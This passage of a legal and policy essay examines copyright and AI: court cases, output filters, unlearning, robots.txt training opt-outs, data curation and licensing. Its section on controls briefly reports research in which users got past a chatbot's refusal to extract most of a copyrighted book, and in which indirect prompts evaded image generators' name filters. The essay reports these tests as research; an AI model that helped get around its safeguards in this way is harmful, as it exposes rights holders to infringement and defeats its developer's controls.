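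He thought Like Company's own example probably fails. The article was freely accessible, with no paywall to bypass, and Gemini's answer does not appear to repeat the article's form of expression. The answer is also a poor substitute for the original because it includes an invented pool. A single answer would be weak evidence of systematic reuse anyway. The Hungarian court will have to decide these points. Mezei and colleagues had already described the case as "factually murky".

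Gemini's errors help Google under copyright law, but other laws deal with false statements. A German court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two Munich-based publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and to pay 80% of the legal costs, according to PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be*. The court described AI-assisted research as mainly an expression of Google's business activities. Szpunar's fourth step is based on a similar idea, because it can make the provider responsible for wording that no employee wrote or checked.

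### Newspapers against Perplexity in Japan

Japan has no press publishers' right, so its newspapers rely on ordinary copyright. In August 2025 three of them filed suit in the Tokyo District Court against Perplexity, an American company whose search engine answers questions from pages it retrieves. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* alleges that Perplexity used 119,467 of its articles between February and June 2025, and claims about 2.17 billion yen ($14.7 million), or roughly 18,000 yen per article. The *Nikkei* and the *Asahi Shimbun* sued together, seeking 2.2 billion yen each and the deletion of stored articles. They say Perplexity ignored robots.txt and damaged their reputations by attributing false information to their reporting. The cases apparently remained undecided in early December 2026.

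Article 30-4 is unlikely to protect answers that repeat the newspapers' expression, because users read those answers. Perplexity has a better chance under Article 47-5, which covers the display of small parts of works. The judges would have to consider how much of each news story Perplexity displayed, whereas Szpunar asks whether the reader still needs the original. A two-sentence extract that gives away the whole story might therefore pass the Japanese test more easily than the European one.

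### News text and film characters in the United States

*The New York Times* supported its complaint against OpenAI with 100 examples in which GPT-4 continued its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had fed the model parts of the articles. The dispute resembles the one over GEMA's prompts in Munich, but the *Times* supplied more of the text than GEMA did. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in New York let the main copyright claims proceed.

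American judges have also begun to consider summaries, which matter more to most chatbot users than verbatim copying. They ask whether an answer is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original. Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over short summaries that differed from its articles in style and structure. But in October 2025 he allowed novelists to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. A month later, Judge Colleen McMahon let news publishers pursue a claim that summaries produced by the AI company Cohere replaced their articles. The last two rulings only allowed claims to continue, and the defendants can still argue fair use. Even so, both judges drew much the same line as Szpunar between reporting facts and retelling a work.

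Characters are harder for a developer to avoid reproducing, because American copyright can protect a distinctive character in any pose or scene. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, alleging that it produces Darth Vader, Shrek and many other characters when users ask for them. They want damages and a court order to stop the alleged infringement, and they argue that Midjourney could block characters as it already blocks nudity. Midjourney relies on fair use and says its terms forbid users to infringe copyright. Apparently, neither this case nor the *Times*'s had reached a final judgment by early December 2026.

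Chinese courts have ordered companies to filter or remove infringing pictures of Ultraman. In all these countries, a provider that can show it took precautions is in a better position than one that leaves everything to its users, but American judges have not yet decided how much precautions matter.

### How well the controls work

Szpunar does not define "appropriate measures". Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing the answer with the original. That comparison is fairly easy for retrieved text because the operator already has the few pages it fetched. To stop a model from repeating memorized text, the operator needs an index of all the works it wants to protect. Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that statistical systems cannot completely rule out such repetition, Eunseo Hong reports in Courthouse News.

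A typical text filter looks for runs of words that match a protected work and then stops or rewrites the answer. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match, but the model still produced near copies. Exact matching is therefore a poor defence against Szpunar's second step, which also covers close paraphrases.

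Refusals vary widely between products. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four commercial models to continue the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
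| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

Claude refused a casual request, but a determined user could overcome its refusal completely. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the figures are better evidence of how much safeguards can differ than of how today's chatbots behave.

Filters that block names have a similar weakness. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He et al., 2024) found that image generators drew Nintendo's Mario when asked for little more than a plumber in a video game. Checking the finished picture is more reliable than checking the request, but it costs more and requires judging how closely the picture resembles a protected character.

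There is less evidence on how often these controls block lawful uses. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could still answer factual questions about the works they were supposed to stop copying. No method did well on every measure, including reducing copying, preserving this factual knowledge and keeping the model generally useful. When infringement is rare, even a filter that seems accurate can block far more lawful answers than infringing ones. If one answer in 10,000 infringes, a filter that catches it but also blocks 1% of lawful answers will block about 100 lawful answers for each infringing one.

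A filter also has difficulty recognizing a parody, a quotation in a review, or a politician's speech that a newspaper printed in full. Some of its errors depend on the country. The text of *Winnie-the-Pooh* has been free to copy in the United States since 2022 but remains under copyright in the United Kingdom until the end of 2026. A worldwide block would deny Americans a lawful use that a filter based on the user's country could allow.

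Links to sources do not make an infringing answer lawful, and they seem to send very few readers to the publisher. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in about 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The links may also be wrong. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's paid version identified nearly a third of 90 extracts from articles whose publishers had blocked its crawler. It may have found copies or quotations elsewhere, so this does not prove that it bypassed the blocks. Even a provider that respects every paywall can retrieve a pirated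 copy from another site.

### Whether publishers can bargain

Szpunar expects his test to help publishers sell licences. He thinks they are in "a strong bargaining position" because they can block scraping and sue over recognizable answers. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees.

Schrepel disputes this, pointing out that a refusal can hurt the publisher more than the chatbot. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler may also disappear from the search results that bring it readers, because Google, as Szpunar acknowledges, uses the same bots for both purposes. According to Schrepel, five competition authorities have examined this market since 2020, and the opinion cites none of them.

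Google says publishers have many controls (AFP). One of them, Google-Extended, can keep a site out of the Gemini app's answers without removing it from search, but it has not covered the AI summaries in search. This weakens Schrepel's objection for the Gemini app, the product in *Like Company*, but not for the search summaries, which probably take the most readers from publishers.

A better reply is that the scope of the right need not depend on bargaining power. A close paraphrase reuses the publisher's expression whether or not the publisher can afford to refuse a deal, and regulators can address unequal power separately. Szpunar took this view in a 2025 opinion on Italian rules that let a regulator set criteria for payments between Meta and publishers and help resolve disagreements. *EU's top court adviser sides with Italy in Meta Platforms dispute* (Foo and Meijer, 2025) reports that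 he accepted these powers as long as they only assist the parties and leave them free to contract. This reply answers the objection to his infringement test but not the objection to his prediction about licences, because a small publisher in a country without such a regulator may have a right that it cannot afford to use.

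## Choosing training data for a model sold everywhere

A developer that wants to sell one model everywhere has to account for conflicting rules on training before it trains the model, when it decides which works to copy. An operator can later filter a chatbot's answers for users in one country, such as Hungary, but nobody can remove an article from the model just for those users. Users in every country get their answers from the same weights, and no identifiable part of those weights belongs to a single work.

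### Why a work is hard to remove after training

Training adjusts the weights in a very large number of small steps. In simplified form, each step is:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the model's error on the current batch would change if that weight increased. A batch contains passages from many works, so each training step combines their influence. The gradient also depends on the weights left by earlier steps, so an article used in the first week slightly alters every later step. Even if a developer had recorded the article's own contribution, subtracting it would not remove these later effects.

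The sure way to get a model that never learned from the article is to train a new one without it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a model with 70 billion weights that a group of Swiss universities trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 processors. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this model. If each processor managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about six weeks. The developer would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and the safety tests. No company is likely to do this for one newspaper article, although leaving the article out of its next model would take almost no extra work.

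*Machine unlearning* is cheaper than retraining a model from scratch. The developer trains the finished model further to make a chosen text less probable, for example by reversing the adjustments that training on that text would normally make. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such methods on models with seven billion weights, using Harry Potter books and news articles as the texts to remove. Most methods reduced word-for-word repetition to some extent, but they often made the model worse at other tasks. They also performed poorly when removing large amounts of text or handling successive requests, as a developer would have to do if thousands of publishers objected.

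*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose modules are trained on separate datasets, so an operator can leave out a module without further training. A company could in principle train a separate module on French newspapers and switch it off for users in France. However, it would have to plan this before training, and it would still have copied the newspapers to train the module.

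### From crawler to training file

None of the copyright laws discussed here requires a developer to train on a work. Japan allows training on articles whose publishers object, but a company that leaves those articles out breaks no Japanese rule. A developer can therefore follow the strictest rule it faces in any country at each step of preparing its data, though this leaves it with less data.

| Step | What a cautious developer does | Where the pressure comes from |
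|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Gives its crawler a public name and stays out of paywalled pages | The EU's requirement of lawful access |
| Opt-outs | Reads robots.txt and other signals, and stores the result with each page | The EU's AI Act and China's data standard |
| Pirate sources | Excludes shadow libraries, including those inside ready-made datasets | *Bartz* in the United States, and Szpunar's opinion in the EU |
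| Duplicates | Removes repeated texts, which models are more likely to memorize | The Munich judgment on song lyrics |
| Records | Notes the source, date and licence of each file | The EU's training summary and China's collection records |

A website can set rules for a specific crawler in its robots.txt file only if the crawler has a public name. OpenAI's training crawler identifies itself as GPTBot, Anthropic's as ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's as CCBot. The site's operator writes separate lines for each name and has to add more whenever another company starts crawling. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) looked for sites that object to AI crawlers by searching for eleven such names and the wildcard that applies to every crawler.

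Google-Extended, one of the eleven, is a label that site operators can use in robots.txt, not a crawler. Google collects pages with Googlebot, mainly for its search engine. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Google-Extended* that the label controls whether Google may use those pages to train Gemini models and to ground answers in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, its platform for businesses. Cornelißen reports that Advocate General Szpunar expressly accepts the label as an opt-out. Because Googlebot copies the page for search anyway, Google has to keep track of the objection and apply it later, when it assembles training data.

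Publishers can easily confuse this label with a newer control. In June 2026 Google began testing a switch that removes a site from AI features in search, after the British competition authority imposed a binding requirement, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that using this switch does not opt a site out of training.

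A website may object to AI training after an archive has already copied its pages. Suppose Common Crawl copies a page in 2022, the site blocks AI crawlers in 2024, and a developer trains on the copy in 2026. The page stays in the archive because Common Crawl follows the robots.txt file as it was on the day of the crawl. EU law has not settled whether the 2024 objection covers the 2026 training. If the developer has a dated copy of the 2022 file, it can prove that the file contained no objection then. A more cautious developer checks the current file before every training run, but this still misses some owners. For example, a newspaper that closed in 2023 may have no current robots.txt file, and whoever now owns its web address may have no rights in its articles.

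Blocking known pirate sites helps only with material a developer crawls itself. Many developers obtained the pirated books in Books3 as part of the Pile, a larger ready-made dataset, so a developer also has to check what is in each dataset it gets from others.

Open licences need checking too. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe "license laundering", in which someone reposts another person's work under a licence the owner never gave. They excluded several popular collections for this reason while building the Common Pile, a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text. They also found that a licence on a web dataset often covers only the collection, while each page's author keeps the copyright in that page. A Creative Commons notice on a page may apply only to a single photograph. They therefore checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and kept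 only those where everything had an open licence.

To remove duplicates, Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as the same if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. This threshold catches a reposted article with a new headline but not a long quotation in a review. Deduplication reduces memorization but normally leaves one copy of the work in the collection.

### How reposting defeats an opt-out

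An opt-out in robots.txt applies only to that website, but the works on it often appear elsewhere. Fan and colleagues measured this in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They removed every site whose robots.txt blocked the AI crawlers on their list in January 2025, then searched the remaining documents for any that shared a run of 50 tokens with pages from three of the removed sites.

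| Original site | Matching documents before removal | Matching documents after removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

A match doesn't always mean that an opt-out was lost. Many of the remaining *New York Times* matches were articles that other sites had republished, but most of the Stack Exchange matches were passages that both sites had quoted from elsewhere, including Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Medical Xpress itself republishes press releases and agency reports, so another site may have had as much right to the text.

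A developer could remove more copies of the articles it has excluded by comparing those articles with its whole collection. But it would have to keep the articles, or at least fingerprints of them, which means copying works whose owners have opted out. A publisher could solve this problem by supplying the fingerprints itself. The developer would still have to distinguish unauthorized copies from licensed reprints and lawful quotations, and robots.txt doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

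### One opt-out for several companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced support for a single training opt-out in robots.txt. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* explains that site operators previously had to maintain separate rules for every provider. The design is by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. In Kelley, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site operator writes an ordinary group of robots.txt lines but names a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go:

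```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This example, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, lets a site object to training on everything except its press kit. Kelley added no new commands, partly because existing software may ignore lines it does not recognize. However, Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a wildcard rule never matches the new name. A site that already blocks every crawler must still add these lines to express the shared preference.

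The four companies plan to apply the signal at different times and in different ways.

| Company | Existing training control | Plan for the shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | NoArchive and NoCache tags on web pages | Follow it from 1 February 2027, as it crawls |
| Google | Google-Extended | Follow it from early 2027, as if the site had blocked Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | Rules for GPTBot | Follow it "in the coming months" |
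| Anthropic | Rules for ClaudeBot | Already building support, with no start date |

Google interprets the signal more broadly than its name suggests. Google-Extended also covers grounding, so if a site objects to training, Gemini Apps will not be able to use its pages for answers either. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's statement that a site can avoid this by setting Google-Extended separately. Cornelißen's comment that the signal covers only training is therefore right about the draft but not about Google's plan.

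Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* introduced the company's tags as a training control in 2023. Rijo reports that Microsoft will stop treating them as one on 1 March 2027. A small publisher that added a tag in 2023 and has not checked it since will then lose its opt-out with Microsoft. The publisher could still argue in an EU court that the tag is a machine-readable objection, since the directive does not let each developer choose the format.

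The signal is not yet an official standard. The AI preferences working group (AIPREF) of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has adopted two other drafts. One defines the uses a site may object to, and the other explains how to write the objections in robots.txt. Kelley submitted the new signal as an individual, which anyone may do. The group had not considered it when Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, described the process in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). She reports that the group is close to agreeing on definitions of AI training and search, but that members still disagree about grounding and other uses of a page while a model is answering. She thinks the signal may become the usual method whatever the IETF decides, because the four companies are so large.

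She also criticizes the lack of a matching signal for search. Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market, could have let publishers allow search and refuse training in one place.

The new signal is not limited to Europe, but according to Cooper, the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice was part of the reason for AIPREF. If enough websites adopt the signal, other signatories of the Code's copyright chapter may have to follow it too, because they have promised to respect widely used protocols. Meta and xAI made no such promise and are not among the four companies.

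### What compliance costs

Restrictions on crawling spread quickly once publishers learned how developers used their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, robots.txt rules had fully restricted at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and more than 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources.

Three projects give some idea of what a developer loses by respecting such restrictions.

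| | Fan and colleagues | Kandpal and colleagues | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unnamed test models | Comma | Apertus |
| Web pages and other texts used | Sites that did not block AI crawlers in January 2025 | Only public-domain and openly licensed works | Web pages, with the opt-outs of January 2025 also applied to older crawls |
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion |
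| Training tokens | 100 billion in the main test | 1 trillion and 2 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Compared with | The same model, trained with the opted-out sites included | Other models of similar size and training budget | Other published models |
| Result | Average score of 42.8, against 42.5 with the opted-out sites | The 1-trillion-token version led on over half the tests | Close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests |

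Only Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of opt-outs, by training otherwise identical models with and without opted-out data. The compliant model scored slightly higher overall, but its lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns with two possible answers. It scored 57.5 there and the other model scored 52.2, while guessing would score about 50. On the other nine tests, the compliant model averaged 41.1 and the other 41.4. Neither difference means much, because the comparison used only one model of each kind.

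Removing opted-out sites shrank the collection by 8%, but both models trained on the same number of tokens. The experiment therefore tested the effect of losing certain kinds of pages, not of having less text, so the result is less reassuring for a developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find and cannot replace the missing 8%.

The researchers found clearer losses in specialized knowledge when they excluded opted-out sites. They took a compliant model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and continued training it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from opted-out medical sites. Including those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding opted-out news sites had no clear effect. But the medical sites contained about ten times as much text as the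 news sites, so these results do not show that a medical page improves a model more than a news article does.

Even removing 1,158 news publishers from the compliant data barely changed the general scores. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to reposted articles and to other sites that report the same facts. Copyright owners will find this unsatisfying, since compliance has little effect on scores partly because some of their articles are still in the data. An opt-out that covered every copy of a work might lower scores more.

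The Common Pile follows a much stricter rule and includes only works that are free of copyright or whose owners have given a general permission. Its eight terabytes come from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. The Comma models, trained on this data, do well on academic knowledge and programming but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the data contain too few personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sport, which rarely carry an open licence.

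The limited amount of openly licensed text is a bigger problem. The researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens, and repetition brings diminishing returns. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. That comparison mixes the effects of licensing and training budget, but it suggests that there is not yet enough openly licensed text to train a leading model on it alone.

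Apertus comes closest to commercial scale. Its developers also used a variant of the *Goldfish* objective, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation. The model does not learn to predict those tokens from that passage, so it has trouble reciting the whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this prevented word-for-word recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times. The method might help a developer respond to the Munich court's finding that memorized lyrics are copies, but it does not address the copies made for training. Nobody trained a second Apertus with the excluded pages added to its data, so its scores do not show how much the opt-outs affected performance.

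These results make it doubtful that respecting robots.txt would ruin a general model, but they don't show how much worse a frontier model would perform. Fan and colleagues caution that their models were too small to test mathematical and scientific reasoning properly, and that larger models memorize more. No developer appears to have published a comparison of two frontier models, one trained with opted-out works and one without.

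### What developers promise and what crawlers do

OpenAI says its support for the shared signal is voluntary and that it will keep respecting its existing crawler controls. Its announcement does not limit either promise to Europe. On the same day, it published a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone", so honouring opt-outs does not mean OpenAI thinks American law requires it to. Google says the signal is consistent with the EU's Code of Practice. Apple also honours robots.txt opt-outs for the models behind its own products, according to Fan and colleagues.

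Following opt-outs worldwide is simpler than following only European ones, because a robots.txt file doesn't show which country's law protects the works on a site, and many European publishers use a .com address. A developer that followed only European opt-outs would have to guess where millions of owners live, and could guess wrong about the publishers most likely to complain.

These promises mostly concern future crawling. OpenAI's announcement does not mention pages the company already has, and Microsoft's plan to apply the signal "as it crawls" suggests that older copies will not be covered immediately. Apertus's developers went further by applying recent opt-outs to old crawls, and published their data-preparation scripts so that others can check the result. Outsiders cannot check a commercial developer's training data in this way. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training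 opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers will depend on the companies to honour the signal.

Website logs provide some independent evidence. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. The study covers one institution and includes many bots unrelated to training, so it does not show that any particular developer broke its promise. Crawlers that pretend to be ordinary browsers also go undetected in logs, and a stranger's program may be mistaken for a company's crawler if it uses the same name.

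A publisher can compare its server logs with the training data summary that the AI Act requires. If it blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in 2023 and then finds its domain in the summary for a 2026 model, OpenAI may have ignored the block, used an older copy or obtained the pages from someone else. The collection dates and crawler names in the summary should help the publisher work out which. But if another site reposted the articles, the summary will at most list that site, and the publisher may never notice.

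## Choosing where to train, where to sell and what to pay

Besides leaving works out of the training data, a developer facing conflicting copyright laws can build different models for different regions, train in a country that allows the copying, keep its product out of a difficult market, or pay the copyright owners. Its choice depends partly on how much of its data it could lawfully use anyway.

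### One dataset in five legal systems

Suppose a company is building a general-purpose chatbot and has five items in its collection:

- an article from a French newspaper's open website, whose robots.txt file validly opts out of AI training;
- a pirated novel from a shadow library;
- a novel that the company bought in print and scanned, with no reservation of rights in it;
- a picture that a Japanese illustrator posted online without any objection to training;
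- a magazine archive, under a licence for training in any country from a publisher that owns all the rights.

The table shows whether the company may copy each item for training if it does all the copying in the place named. The answers are for a case where the newspaper sells no database for analysis and the company offers its chatbot to the public in China.

| Item | EU | United States | Japan | South Korea | China |
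|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opted-out article | Prohibited | Unsettled | Allowed | Unsettled | Prohibited |
| Pirated novel | Prohibited | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Prohibited |
| Scanned novel | Unsettled | Unsettled | Allowed | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Japanese illustration | Unsettled | Unsettled | Allowed | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Licensed archive | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

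Some of the unsettled entries are much safer than others. The EU's mining exception probably covers the scanned novel and the illustration, although *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) notes that its application to training is still contested. In the United States, the scanned novel is less risky than the pirated one because of *Bartz*. China's prohibition on the opted-out article comes only from a recommended standard.

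The illustrator's nationality makes no difference, so Japan's Article 30-4 is no defence if the company copies her picture in Germany.

Only the licensed archive is allowed everywhere. This gives some support to the "Inescapable Licensing Horizon" in the subtitle of Rosati's *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* (2025). But licensing is difficult at scale. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes economic research that distinguishes small models, trained on collections with identifiable owners, from models trained on the whole web, for which licensing in advance is infeasible.

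### One strict rule, or several models

The Swiss developers of Apertus honored opt-outs in all their web data, wherever the owners lived. This avoids breaching the EU's prohibition on copying opted-out articles, and the experiments so far suggest that it reduces a general model's performance only slightly.

However, some countries have stricter rules than the European opt-out. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India has a closed list of permitted purposes, and lawyers should assume that it does not cover unlicensed mining. Companies probably cannot train on protected works in the UK without licences either, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. A developer that followed the strictest rule would need permission for almost everything. One that respects only opt-outs can still face claims from American copyright owners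 who never objected, and from anyone whose work the model has memorized.

With regional versions, a developer could still train the model it sells outside Europe on opted-out works. No company appears to have published such a pair of models for copyright reasons. The nearest examples are regional products. In November 2025 Tencent (2025) announced a global launch of its Hunyuan 3D engine, which generates three-dimensional objects, and Tencent Cloud (2026) has separate terms for the "Global" version. Neither document says that the weights differ from those Tencent uses in China. Apple went further and chose Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China, according to a February 2025 statement by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai. China's filing rules are a more obvious reason for that choice than copyright.

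A developer that builds regional versions also has to train them in different places. If it trains both versions in Germany, using opted-out articles to train one of them infringes German copyright, even if nobody in Germany uses that version.

### Training abroad, or staying out of a market

British companies already train abroad. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government's assessment of possible reforms, said in March that the government knew of no frontier models trained in British data centres. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has trained such models elsewhere. Training abroad largely protects a developer from British claims over the training copies, as Getty found in its case against Stability AI. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) argues that it offers little protection if the developer then distributes weights that contain copies of works.

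Legislatures can also change the conditions of sale. In 2025 Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed that developers who market models in the UK should have to comply with British copyright law when training them. Parliament did not adopt her proposal. The government considered a similar rule in its 2026 assessment but did not choose a preferred option.

In the best-known example of withholding a model, Meta said in 2024 that it would not release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* attributes the decision to privacy regulation, so the case is weak evidence that copyright drives companies out of a market. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that the download site Hugging Face blocked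 EU users from accessing the later Llama 3.2.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still denies rights in the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU and companies based there, but it exempts the end users of products that contain the models. An American company may therefore offer people in Paris an app built on Llama 4, even though a Parisian start-up may not build the same app. Any infringing answers from the model can still reach European users through such products.

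Tencent's (2025) licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 is stricter. It excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea, and forbids even the use of generated pictures there. Tencent gives no reason for excluding them. Copyright does not explain the choice well, because the licence does not exclude the United States, which has large statutory damages. AI regulation is a better explanation for the EU and South Korea, but the UK has no general AI law.

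A developer that stays out of a market avoids its conditions of sale and most claims over local use, but gives up revenue. Staying out also does not excuse copying the developer did at home. Companies may threaten to leave more often than they actually leave. The UK government notes that leading developers have not withdrawn their models from the EU in response to its transparency rules.

### Licences and settlements

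A worldwide licence solves more of the problem than any change of location because it can cover collection, training and answers in every country. In May 2025 *The New York Times* agreed to let Amazon train on its articles (Axios, *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*, 2025). That December, Meta signed deals with seven publishers, including CNN and Fox News, Digiday reports. Meta has since added the magazine company Condé Nast (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026).

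Most companies do not publish their prices. The figures below come from Everything-PR (2026), PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing*, and the UK government's assessment. Everything-PR warns that few of the deal terms have been confirmed by both parties.

| Owner and developer | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
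| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $2,500 to the author for each book |

At the HarperCollins rate, payments to authors for the roughly 482,000 works in the *Bartz* settlement would total about $1.2 billion. Licensing the books might therefore have cost Anthropic about as much as the settlement did, and the licenses could have covered future models too.

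The same approach does not work for the open web. Even at ten cents a page, ten billion pages would cost $1 billion, and the developer would first have to find the owners. The UK government puts the market for training datasets at about 1% of global AI investment in 2024. That suggests developers could pay more for data, though the share is low partly because they have taken so much without paying.

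A licence covers only the works that the licensor controls, so other owners can still sue. A publisher can also license its work to one developer and sue another, as Condé Nast did when it made a deal with OpenAI and then joined a lawsuit against Cohere. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, the Copyright Alliance's Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

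Many licences also have little to do with training. Rob Kelly has logged 99 AI licensing deals and finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their articles in its answers and whether it credits them. In an American fair use case, a developer could argue that such a retrieval deal does not prove that anyone pays for training.

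### A comparison with invented numbers

A developer can compare the five choices by adding up what each one costs:

total cost = value lost by excluding data + cost of another model + lost revenue + licences + (probability of liability × amount)

Suppose a company sells a chatbot worldwide and is deciding what to do about European works whose owners have opted out. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

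| Choice | Excluded data | Another model | Lost revenue | Licences | Expected damages and fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect opt-outs everywhere | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% × 400 = 20 | **80** |
| Build a separate European model | 20 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10% × 400 = 40 | **150** |
| Train on everything in a permissive country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% × 400 = 120 | **120** |
| Stay out of Europe | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 10% × 400 = 40 | **290** |
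| License the works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 5% × 400 = 20 | **110** |

The company should respect the opt-outs and train without the works. Excluding them would lose $60 million in value, while licensing them would cost $90 million and carry the same legal risk. If the lost value rose above $90 million, the company should buy the licences.

A court ruling could also reverse the decision about where to train. If the Court of Justice held that model weights are not copies and that Europe's rules do not apply to training abroad, the probability of liability for training abroad might fall from 30% to 15%. Training abroad would then cost $60 million and be the cheapest option, as it is whenever that probability is below 20%.

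The value of the excluded data is hard to estimate. *The economics of copyright and AI*, by the economist Christian Peukert (2025), cites evidence that language models answer questions about copyrighted books better if they were trained on those books. A company whose users ask about novels would lose more by excluding novels from its training data than one whose users write code.

The damages are also hard to estimate. The theoretical maximum in *Bartz* was about $72 billion, so even a 1% chance of paying it would add $720 million to the expected cost. Expected cost also doesn't show whether a developer could survive losing. In the table, a 5% risk of a $400 million judgment has an expected cost of $20 million, but the judgment itself would bankrupt a start-up with $50 million in the bank.

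### Whether copyright law changes where companies train

The evidence that copyright law changes where companies train is thin. *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Peukert, 2025) has the most relevant figures, comparing countries with different copyright exceptions. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, Peukert reports that permissive countries produce 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones, after controlling for income, population and research spending.

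These are correlations, and they concern patents and new companies, which may not be in the country where a model is trained. The classification is also doubtful because it puts the UK in the most permissive group, with the United States and Japan. The UK government says existing evidence suggests that British law effectively prohibits training foundation models in the UK.

The government also reports that British companies' share of notable AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. Copyright may have contributed to the decline but cannot easily explain it, since the UK loosened its law in 2014 by adding an exception for non-commercial text and data mining. The government mentions computing power and energy costs as other possible causes.

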